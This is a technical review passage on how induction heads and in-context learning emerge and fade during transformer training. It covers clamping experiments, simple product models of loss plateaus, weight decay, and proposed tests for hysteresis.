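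Nonlinear networks can also have two stable states as the amount of data changes. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, a theoretical study from 1999, gives a single-unit example. A second state with small weights and low test error appears when a scaled measure of the amount of data reaches 12, and it becomes the preferred state at about 15. With stronger weight decay, adding data no longer causes a jump in this model, so a search for hysteresis in grokking should vary the amount of data at several strengths of weight decay.

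## Induction heads in language models and small transformers

An induction circuit has several parts, and each does little to lower the loss until the others work too. Deep linear networks have the same kind of dependence, which can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement even in a network with only one stable state. Experiments on small transformers support this explanation for induction heads. However, no published experiment seems to have changed the training data or weight decay after the heads formed and then reversed the change.

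### The circuit on a short sequence

In the sequence K 7 Q 2 K, an induction circuit predicts 7, because 7 followed K the first time. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide this computation into five steps:

1. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position.
2. That head copies the token it finds there into the vector at the current position. The vector at 7 now also records that K came before it, and the vector at the 2 records Q.
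3. A head in the second layer reads different parts of these vectors for different purposes. It takes its query from the current token, its keys from the information the first layer added, and its values mainly from the tokens themselves.
4. The second head compares the query with the keys. The query K matches the key at the second position, where the added information is also K.
5. The second head copies the token at that position, 7, into the prediction.

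The head in steps 1 and 2 is called a previous-token head, and the one in steps 3 to 5 is the induction head.

The matching step can look abrupt even if the weights behind it change smoothly. Suppose the match adds β to the score of the second position, and all five positions otherwise score zero. The second position then receives a share e^β/(e^β + 4) of the attention, which is 20% at β = 0, 83% at β = 3 and 99% at β = 6. Most of the increase therefore happens before β reaches 3.

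### Four changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, they found four changes between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens:

- Induction heads formed.
- The in-context learning score went from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token of a text about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.
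- The training loss fell faster for a short time, which produced a visible bump in the curve.
- The model's predictions began to change in a different direction. To measure this, Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on 10,000 separate tokens at each checkpoint and plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied.

The changes in individual predictions are consistent with the models having learned a copying rule. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the window, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

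The four changes could still have a common cause. For example, models might learn at this time to combine information across layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that the circuit no longer needed a previous-token head. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j is a mixture of the ordinary keys at that position and the one before it:

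new key at j = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is small, the key at 7 in the example comes mostly from K, so a single layer can find the match. One-layer models, which otherwise barely develop in-context learning, did so with this change, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

This is good evidence that when the change happens depends on how easily the circuit can form. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads after training, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not do this in their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the changes coincide, based on only 15 checkpoints per model.

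None of this shows a discontinuous transition. The architecture is fixed before training starts, so an experimenter can't change it back to look for hysteresis. The window also lasts about as long as all the training before it. It looks narrow on a plot of a large model's training because it ends within the first 1% or 2% of the run.

### Dates in later models

Later measurements on Pythia, a public series of models, broadly agree with these timings. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses 22 checkpoints each from models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and reports that the circuit forms sharply between 1 and 4 billion training tokens.

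The dates vary more for three larger models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026). Xu gave each model sequences containing a random pair of tokens A B and, later, a second A. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu also counted attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached a milestone.

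| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus, according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are attention sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

The checkpoints are too far apart to establish that induction heads form three or four times later on DCLM than on the Pile, as these figures suggest. The 20-billion-token figure for OLMoE comes from its first published checkpoint, so its heads may have formed much earlier. OLMo had two of its final three induction heads by 10 billion tokens. For Pythia, Xu's main analysis includes no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. A separate calibration in the same paper includes one at about 2.1 billion, and by then the strongest head attended to B 125 times as strongly as to other positions.

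In the two models that Xu lists under DCLM, half of the heads became attention sinks only after 11 to 21 times as many tokens as the induction circuit took to form, so the two changes were separate events. In Pythia, both changes had begun by 6 billion tokens, and the checkpoints are too widely spaced to separate them.

Xu describes the growth of sinks in OLMo as a sharp phase transition because their share jumps from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. But these checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the data can't show whether the change was abrupt. In OLMoE, which routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the share rises more gradually. Xu says both models were trained on the same corpus, so the shape of the curve seems to depend on architecture as well as data.

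The number of induction heads settles early, but which heads qualify continues to change. The heads that first pass Xu's test overlap by only about a third with those passing at the end of training. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to B more than 150 times as strongly as to other positions, but later lost almost all of that preference. In OLMo, one of the final three heads reached the threshold only at the last checkpoint. An experiment on hysteresis should therefore measure the whole model's copying ability, since one head may weaken while another takes over.

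Researchers have also looked for signs that a head is about to form. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's outputs spread over. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, and the head had passed the attention threshold by 6.3 billion. Xu calls this a roughly twelvefold lead in tokens, but the head could have passed the threshold at any time after the 1.1 billion checkpoint, so the lead may be only twofold. Other specialised heads also show such a rise, so it doesn't identify an induction head in advance. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tested a different signal, based on the weights of the future previous-token head. This signal changed at the same time as the head's behaviour, so it gave no useful warning.

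*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a 14-million-parameter Pythia model retrained with a checkpoint every 100 steps, which shows the order of events more clearly than less frequent checkpoints would. The induction score of certain heads began to rise just before the losses on repeated parts of a sequence became strongly linked. This suggests that the attention pattern appears slightly before it affects predictions.

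### Clamping parts of the circuit

Watching a normal training run cannot show why the circuit forms suddenly, because all its parts develop together. Singh and colleagues therefore trained small transformers in which some parts of the circuit worked perfectly from the start, a method they call clamping.

Their task used images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled images of different characters, followed by another image of one of those characters. The network had to predict this last image's label. The labels changed randomly from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. The networks had two attention layers with eight heads each.

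Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, well above the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels. The networks had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence but gave both equal probability. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads appeared. The networks also handled characters they had never seen, so they had learned a general copying rule.

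Singh and colleagues simplified the circuit to a single induction head in the second layer and fixed different steps of the computation throughout training.

| Steps fixed from the start | Steps left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention pattern | 2 to 5 | much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | 3 to 5 | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
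| Copying to the output | first layer and matching | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | matching in the second layer | close to a smooth exponential |
| The full matching operation | copying to the output | a smooth exponential |

The sudden drop disappeared when only one part remained to be learned. Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits produce the drop: the first-layer computation, second-layer matching and label copying. Earlier researchers focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

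The clamps are stronger evidence than measurements from a normal run. Singh and colleagues took each checkpoint from a normal run, replaced the matching step with a perfect version and tested how well the copying step worked. Copying still seemed to emerge suddenly. The model had learned copying slowly because matching was poor, and replacing the matching step afterwards doesn't undo that. Only training with perfect matching from the start showed that copying can improve smoothly.

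The evidence has two limitations. None of the clamps left only the first-layer computation to learn, so Singh and colleagues did not show directly that this part also develops smoothly. Fixing the first layer also made the task slightly easier, because it kept apart information that a normal network adds together.

The circuit is also redundant. In the full network, removing any one second-layer head hardly affected accuracy, although the strongest head could reach 98% on its own. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head active, and every head eventually learned the task, but later than the full network did. Extra heads therefore speed up learning, and measuring a head's contribution by removing it can badly underestimate that contribution.

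### A plateau without a second stable state

Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a model in which the output is the product of three parts. If each part is a single number and the correct output is 1, this is the three-layer linear network with one weight per layer, but without weight decay. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate bc(1 − abc), and b and c follow the same rule with the letters exchanged. So each part changes slowly until the other two have grown.

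If all three parts start at the same value x, they stay equal, and

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³).

While x is small, the last factor is close to 1, and the solution is approximately x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). Starting from x₀ = 0.01, x takes about 50 units of time to double. After 90 units x is about 0.1, so the output x³ is still only 0.1% of its final value. The output reaches 10% of its final value at about t = 98 and 90% at about t = 100. Starting from x₀ = 0.001, the same rise happens at about t = 1,000.

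Clamping a part means setting it to 1. With one part clamped, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x²), and with two clamped, dx/dt = 1 − x. The table compares the three cases.

| Parts left to learn | Time to 10% of the final output, from 0.01 | The same, from 0.001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Three | 98 | 998 | 2.0 |

The rise takes almost the same time in all three cases, but it looks sudden with three parts because the plateau before it is so long. The delay with three parts is also much more sensitive to the starting value. A tenfold smaller start makes it about ten times longer, whereas in the logistic equation the same change adds a fixed amount of time.

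This model's only stable state is the solution, abc = 1. The weights can otherwise stop changing only if at least two of the parts are zero, and then a small change that makes the product positive always lowers the loss, so the plateau is a saddle plateau. Weight decay would make the zero state stable, as in the three-layer linear networks, but Singh and colleagues don't list it among their training settings.

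They prove that the product model has a saddle point, but only suggest that the transformer's plateau has the same cause. The times in the table also shouldn't carry over to their transformers, because they trained those with Adam. Adam enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients have been small, which should shorten this kind of plateau.

The change in language models is much less abrupt than the one the product model produces from small starting values. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the rise lasted about as long as the delay before it. The product model gives the same ratio of rise to delay when x starts at about 0.25, so the observed curve doesn't require an especially small starting value. Several heads forming at slightly different times would also make the rise longer.

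### Three quantities and the length of the context

A theory of an actual, though simplified, transformer leads to a similar conclusion. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer N pairs of items and labels, then repeated one of the items, and the network had to return that item's label. Items, labels and position markers were random vectors, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

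If the vectors have length D, this network has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all these weights throughout training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors doesn't change the distribution of the data. The gradients then have the same symmetry, so each block of weights keeps a simple pattern and only its strength changes.

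In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and they correspond to the parts of an induction circuit:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers and held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly earlier.

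They then worked out how long the three numbers take to pass ½. The network learns γ first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which contains a little of the correct label. The correct label's share of that average shrinks as 1/N, so γ takes time proportional to N. The network learns β next, which depends on two weak signals. The second layer gives the correct label only about 1/N of its attention, and the untrained first layer supplies only about 1/N of the information needed to find it. The gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N², and β takes time proportional to N². Once the network has learned β and γ, the gradient on α is strong, so it learns α soon after.

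This order may also explain the 50% plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A network that has learned γ but not the other two returns a mixture of the labels in the context, so with two labels, each gets half the probability.

The time for the complete head to emerge grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples it. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that, for transformers on a related recall task, the length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it about 4.8 times longer. The plateau also grew with vocabulary size to the power 0.79. The similar scaling with the number of pairs is encouraging because the tasks and training methods were different.

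The theory predicts no critical context length above which the head fails to form. Training runs of a fixed length would still show an apparent limit, like several of the limits on the maps of grokking. With four times as much training, the head should form in contexts with up to twice as many pairs.

The product model never moves if all three factors start at exactly zero. Muşat and colleagues' network also starts at zero but still learns, because untrained attention already passes on some information. Its learning is delayed because the gradients are weak, though not zero. The proof shows that training reaches the induction head from this starting point without meeting a barrier. It does not rule out other stable states elsewhere or include weight decay.

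In 2023, Reddy had proposed a three-parameter model of the same kind in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*. According to Muşat and colleagues, its parameters set the attention scores directly and correspond exactly to α, β and γ. They went further by deriving from gradient descent how a transformer learns these parameters. Singh and colleagues point out that Reddy tracked the parts of the circuit during normal training, which shows how their development is correlated but not which part delays the others.

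### How the data change the date

Singh and colleagues list Reddy's work among several studies that found that training data affect when in-context learning appears. Their clamping method shows which part of the circuit is responsible. Increasing the number of characters delayed the sudden drop by slowing the matching step but not the copying step. Increasing the number of labels delayed it by slowing the copying step. In the product model, slowing a single part is also enough to delay the whole circuit.

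*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to an induction head in Pythia language models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. It uses influence functions, which combine the gradient from a training example with the gradient of a chosen measurement to predict how giving the example more weight would change the measurement. The estimates cover every example in a window around the formation of the heads.

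The most influential 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many contained highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX or a repeated meaningless string. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models, ignoring the gradients from these examples delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating the examples made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads, which strengthens the link that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

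The influential examples were spread evenly over the window rather than concentrated near the sudden rise, and examples from other parts of the window could replace those from the 100 steps in which the heads emerged. The induction score kept rising even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples in those steps. A special batch of data is therefore unlikely to trigger the change. Chen and colleagues describe the change as steady accumulation followed by a rapid rise, which fits a saddle plateau well. But they analysed only the window around the heads' formation, so the even spread may not extend to the rest of training.

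Their runs also provide evidence on whether neighbouring training paths diverge. Models trained with fewer or more of the influential examples eventually reached similar induction scores, which suggests that the changes affected when induction developed but not its final level. But this is weak evidence against two stable states, because the runs changed only a small part of the data for a limited time. A larger change could still have sent some models to a different state.

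Stronger changes to the data can keep induction heads from forming during a run. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the loss weight of tokens that induction can predict. Reducing this weight almost entirely prevented induction heads in their small language models. Raising it fourfold made the heads form earlier and more strongly, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes another way to suppress induction throughout training, using data in which copying cannot predict the correct next token.

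*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines how the formation of induction heads depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. When both measures were high, at about 0.9, heads formed regardless of the distribution of token frequencies, provided that neighbouring tokens depended on one another. When both were between 0.1 and 0.3, heads formed only with a Zipf distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

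The boundary on this map is not necessarily discontinuous. The scores come from the end of training, so some models without heads may only have needed more time. The boundary also depends on how the experimenters measured the heads. For data with frequent repetition but otherwise independent tokens, heads appeared to be absent by one score but present by other measures. The same caution applies to the results of Wang and Murfet. If a lower weight on some tokens halves the gradient that builds the circuit, the product model predicts a plateau twice as long, so a head that is missing at the end of a short run might still form with more training.

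### The missing test for hysteresis

All these experiments changed the data from the beginning of training or while the heads were forming. None made copying less useful after the heads had formed and then restored the original data. There also appears to be no experiment that changed weight decay at that stage and then restored it, so hysteresis in induction heads remains untested.

Wang and Murfet's method would suit this test because the weight on tokens that induction can predict is a control parameter that an experimenter can raise or lower. The experimenter could start with a model that has induction heads and follow the same protocol as for grokking, lowering this weight and then raising it again. The order parameter could be the extra probability that the model gives to the correct next token in repeated random sequences.

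Without weight decay, the result would be hard to interpret. A circuit that had become useless but harmless might survive only because nothing in training acted on it. The model could then depend on its past even without a barrier, as in linear regression.

Weight decay would shrink the unused circuit, and the experimenter could see whether it grows back. Recovery could be slow even if there is only one stable state. In the product model, a circuit whose parts have shrunk to 0.1 takes about 8 units of time to return to 10% of its full output, and one whose parts have shrunk to 0.01 takes about 98. The experimenter could therefore compare copies with different amounts of the circuit left, as with partly ungrokked networks, and train them for many times the length of the original plateau.

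The experiment would take little compute in small networks. Singh and colleagues trained theirs on a million sequences in about seven minutes on a laptop, and Wang and Murfet's language model has only 3 million parameters. In the character task, the experimenter could instead vary how often the context contains the correct label and repeat the sweep at several strengths of weight decay.

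## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A small transformer that has learned to answer from its context can lose the ability later in the same run, even though its data and training settings stay the same. The loss is gradual in experiments that track it over time. It is less clear whether a sharp boundary separates networks that keep the ability from those that lose it, because most of the evidence comes from separate runs, each at one setting.

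### A task with two solutions

In the standard task, a network labels a ninth handwritten character after seeing eight labelled ones. The task comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) by Stephanie Chan and colleagues. Its images come from Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters with 20 images of each. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight labelled images show the same character as the ninth, the query. Three others show a second character, so the network can't just choose the most frequent label.

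"Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers" found that in-context learning appears most readily when sequences are bursty and the data contain many rare classes. Rarity slows the alternative, storing each character's label in the weights. With 1,600 equally common characters and 32 sequences per training step, each character is the query only about once every 50 steps.

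Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences were not bursty, which is unsurprising because a network can't answer those sequences from the context. In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed that it also fades when every sequence is bursty and the context alone is enough to solve the task.

### What speeds up or slows down the decline

In 2023, Singh and colleagues' standard network had 12 layers and a width of 64. They trained it on 1,600 characters with two seeds, for up to 50 million steps. Fifty million steps cover 1.6 billion sequences out of roughly 10²⁷ possible ones, so almost no sequence appeared twice. The network could store the characters' labels, but memorising whole sequences would have helped it little.

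They then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | about as fast |
| Greater width | higher | slower |
| More images of each character | higher | faster |
| More characters | higher | slower |
| Moderately skewed frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | much later | slower |
| Strongly skewed frequencies (Zipf exponent 2) | never appears | – |

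The number of characters mattered more than the number of images. With 256,000 images in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters of 20 images each than with 1,600 characters of 160 images each.

In-context learning also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the handwriting images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models. This happened on all eight datasets they built, and sooner than with images. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports a slow decline in a classification task with five classes and 30 examples per context. Fading doesn't require induction heads, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it in a one-layer transformer that never forms them.

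In the 2023 experiments, an L2 penalty was the most effective way to prevent in-context learning from declining. Stronger penalties slowed the decline, and at a suitable strength it did not occur before the runs ended. At that strength, in-weights accuracy rose a little and then fell. At strengths above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but in-weights accuracy never rose, so the network was probably too constrained to keep either solution.

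These results suggest that answering from the context requires smaller weights than storing thousands of labels, much as the general rule requires smaller weights than memorisation in Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking. Penalising large weights only in the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but penalising them only in the image-processing layers or only in the small networks between attention layers reduced it. Earlier research had found that those small networks store facts.

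However, a flat curve at the end of these runs is weaker evidence of lasting in-context learning than it looks. The learning rate fell throughout training and was less than 1% of its maximum by step 50 million, so any remaining decline would have been very slow.

### The hybrid that takes over

In 2025, Singh and colleagues experimented with a network small enough to analyse in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each. They trained it on 12,800 characters, with two labelled images in each context. By the end of training, the network named the right label in 0.08% of cases when that label was missing from the context. When the label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time.

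Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning". To see which strategy dominates, they swapped the two labels in the context. If X always had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, the test context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and X is the query. A network that relies on the context outputs 25, and one that uses the hybrid outputs 24.

Both strategies use the induction heads in the second layer to find and copy a label. In the first layer, in-context learning uses previous-token heads, while the hybrid strategy uses heads that attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that this produces a typical image of the character that had the label in training, but they could not verify this directly.

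Several experiments support this account of a shared second layer. One experiment replaced the second layer in copies of the network saved throughout training with the second layer of the final network. Every copy saved after the initial plateau behaved almost as before, including those from the period when in-context learning was strongest. Another froze the first layer at some point in training, and the balance between the two strategies stopped changing.

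Sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. A new network learned very slowly from data whose labels changed between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from the end of a standard training run and kept that layer fixed.

That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once learned in context. To test this, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve. This network's second layer also helped a new network learn in context, but only if it was taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Before then the layer was too undeveloped to help, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

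The hybrid, however, doesn't depend on in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from business. The hybrid's second layer helps in-context learning to form, but the hybrid later displaces it by taking over the first layer.

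### A model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a model in which gradient descent learns four vectors, a, b, c and d. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the hybrid needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, and a and d represent the two possible uses of the first. With asterisks for the correct values, the loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

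The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. Because the loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, perfecting either one removes most of the loss. The constant μ₁ handicaps in-context learning by leaving some loss even when a, b and c are perfect. The last term penalises having both a and d, with strength α.

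In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made the hybrid slower to learn. In-context learning appeared first and then faded as d grew when μ₁ = α = 0.1, but it lasted when μ₁ = 0.

A simplified version shows whether the model has two stable states. Suppose that b and c are already correct, and that a and d equal x and y times their correct values. With the scaling used in the simulations, the loss becomes approximately

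((1 − x)² + μ₁)(1 − y)² + αx²y².

The hybrid state, x = 0 and y = 1, is stable for every μ₁. For α = 0.1, a second stable state with x close to 1 exists when μ₁ is below about 0.076. Raising μ₁ past this value would make in-context learning collapse, and returning μ₁ to zero would not restore it, so the simplified model has hysteresis.

The full model behaves differently because b and c can keep growing. Increasing b by 1% and reducing a and d by 1% leaves both strategies' outputs almost unchanged but lowers the competition penalty by about 4%. A slow drift in this direction eventually removes the in-context state for any positive μ₁. For small μ₁, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/μ₁², so halving μ₁ makes in-context learning last about four times as long. Limiting the size of b and c, perhaps with weight decay, could stop the drift and restore the threshold.

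### Making in-context learning last

According to the model, in-context learning should last if it forms first and is eventually no worse than the hybrid. Singh and colleagues thought in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different images of the same character, whereas the hybrid matches the query to a fixed label. They therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. This did not make the stored pairings easier to learn, because each character still had 20 images.

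In-context learning then lasted in the two-layer network and gave nearly perfect accuracy on the test with swapped labels. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network like those of 2023. This is strong evidence that the quality of the match affects which strategy the network ends up using. But Singh and colleagues compared only the original data with completely matched data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the outcome changes abruptly as the proportion of identical images increases.

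### An account based on prediction errors

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains fading with a model of two predictors that share no circuit. One predictor sees only the query and stores an answer for it, while the other averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to inputs similar to the query. A selector chooses between them separately for each input.

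The context predictor can't eliminate its error if some labels in the context are wrong for the query, because its attention is never perfectly focused. Suppose that k of the L labels in the context are wrong and there are C possible labels. Its loss is then at least

k(1 − εC)/(k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1),

where B limits how sharply attention can focus, and ε is a small probability given to every label. The stored answer has no such floor. After n examples of the same input, its loss exceeds the best possible value by only about ((C − 1)/2)·ln(n)/n.

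In one of their examples, the context has eight labels, ten labels are possible, B = 1, ε = 0.001, and an input has its usual label 99.9% of the time. If five of the eight labels are wrong, the context predictor's loss is at least 0.19, and the stored answer becomes better after roughly 120 examples. If only one is wrong, the loss is at least 0.028, and the stored answer becomes better after about 1,900 examples. In-context learning should therefore last longer for rare inputs and for contexts with fewer distractors.

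Bryan Chan and colleagues use a regret bound to show that the selector can learn from past errors, the only ones available to it. Regret is the total loss so far minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With ordinary gradient methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the average regret per example shrinks to zero. The selector ends up favouring whichever predictor has the lower accumulated loss on each input.

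The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Two-layer transformers trained on more examples relied less on the context, and the change came sooner for common classes than for rare ones. When the inputs were noisy enough to make stored answers unreliable, in-context learning lasted. But the theory doesn't explain why, with very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer stopped using the context even though a network trained only to store answers never did better than one trained to use the context.

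When both strategies can be perfect, the theory makes no firm prediction. Bryan Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning partly faded over millions of steps on Omniglot but lasted in a simpler synthetic task, which they say contradicts the 2023 results. But each context in the synthetic task held a single labelled example, and its label was always the answer. The network only had to copy that label, without matching anything, and the hybrid strategy would have given the same answer.

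The two accounts differ more clearly on how the strategies affect each other. Bryan Chan's model trains the predictors separately, so making answers impossible to store shouldn't slow in-context learning, but it did in the 2025 experiments.

The two accounts also differ on whether in-context learning can recover. In Bryan Chan's model, the context predictor keeps learning even when the selector doesn't use it. Suppose the stored answer's loss has been lower by 0.1 per example for 10,000 examples, and new data then give the context predictor an equal advantage. The accumulated losses balance after another 10,000 examples, and in-context learning should then return. In the coopetition account, the first layer has taken on a different function and would have to relearn the old one, which may never happen while the hybrid still works.

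### Is there a sharp boundary?

Evidence for a discontinuous transition would have to come from varying weight decay or the data, because a gradual rise and fall of in-context learning within one run at fixed settings is neither a jump nor a hysteresis loop.

The 2023 L2 experiments do not show a jump, since in-context learning declined more slowly as the penalty increased. But they cover few penalty strengths, with two seeds each, and every network started from random weights. A slow decline might eventually leave a network with no in-context learning, so the final states could still change abruptly at some penalty strength.

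Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, derive what weight decay should do in a simpler network. An attention head finds the matching item and passes on its label with strength w, while a separate subnetwork stores answers. Once the head works, the loss is approximately

L = ce^(−w) + λw²/2,

where λ is the weight decay on w, and c measures how poorly the subnetwork has memorised the answers. The best w satisfies weʷ = c/λ. For λ = 0.001, it falls gradually as memorisation improves:

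| c | w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 |

This equation has no hysteresis because each value of c has only one minimum, so w would retrace the same values if c rose again.

The conclusion depends on which weights decay. The head also has a matching strength β, which determines how much attention goes to the correct item, and Nguyen and Reddy applied the weight decay of 0.001 to both w and β in their simulation of fading. With 100 items in the context, their loss then has two stable states when c is between about 0.015 and 0.05. At c = 0.03, the head in one state has w = 3.1 and gives the correct item about half of its attention, while in the other state w and β are close to zero. In-context learning would therefore end with a jump, and c would have to rise more than threefold to restore it. An experimenter could raise c by giving some of the memorised items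 new labels.

This mechanism can't explain every case of fading. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning lasts without weight decay on the attention head, and their full one-layer transformer lost it only when the head had stronger weight decay than the rest of the network. But the standard networks of 2023 lost it without any L2 penalty.

The training data seem to produce a much steeper boundary. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, varied how long each Omniglot character kept its label and how often the labels in the context were correct. They trained 819 networks across this task and a second one, for 50,000 steps each. When the context was sometimes wrong, the networks' preference for it fell steeply as the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps approached 1.

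Part of this steepness comes from the correlation scale. At a correlation of 0.95, a character keeps its label for 40 steps on average and is the query about three times in that period. At 0.999, it keeps the label for 2,000 steps and is the query about 160 times. This small change in correlation gives the network about 50 times as many chances to store each label before the label changes, so a smooth improvement in storage could look like a threshold.

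When the context was always correct, the networks that Ku and colleagues trained relied on it rather than on stored answers, even if the labels never changed. The researchers suggest that stored answers may be too hard to learn. But they trained each network on only 6.4 million sequences, and in the 2025 experiments on coopetition, the hybrid did not replace in-context learning until about 20 million. In some of the cases where in-context learning seemed to last, it might fade in longer runs.

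Making the labels easier to memorize reversed the order in which the strategies appeared. With only 100 characters, whose labels were nearly permanent and whose context labels were 95% correct, the network first relied on memorized labels and later switched to using the context. The direction of the switch therefore depends both on which strategy is easier to learn and on which works better in the end.

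### Does the ability return?

The closest test of recovery in these papers used the 2025 networks that trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Singh and colleagues moved copies of such a network to ordinary bursty data at different times. Copies moved early learned to use the context but later lost the ability, and those moved late never learned it.

This shows that the starting point affects the path of training, but it doesn't establish two lasting states. In-context learning is only temporary on ordinary bursty data, so all the copies were moving toward the same final state. Singh and colleagues use the phrase "backwards hysteresis" to mean that a strategy that dominates later in training can influence one that appears earlier, not that there is a loop in a control parameter.

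In other networks, in-context learning faded and then reappeared without any change in the data during training. This happened when Singh and colleagues added the usual feedforward layers (MLPs) between the attention layers and used only five images per character. They could not identify the final strategy of these models and focused on the simpler design. Because the ability can return on its own, a test of recovery would need control runs with constant data, as does a search for hysteresis in grokking.

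The proportion of sequences in which the matching image is identical to the query is a suitable control parameter, because an experimenter can vary it. The experimenter could then follow the protocol for grokking, starting one network from the hybrid and another from in-context learning on completely matched data, then sweeping the proportion down and back up. Repeating this at several strengths of weight decay would also test whether limiting the shared layer restores the threshold in the four-vector model.

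### Evidence from a language model

Fading may be harder to observe in large language models because natural language has many rare words and a skewed frequency distribution, both of which delayed fading in the 2023 experiments. Bryan Chan and colleagues tested a related effect in Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight made-up facts about where people live, such as Kaitlyn living in Kingston, and it then recalled six.

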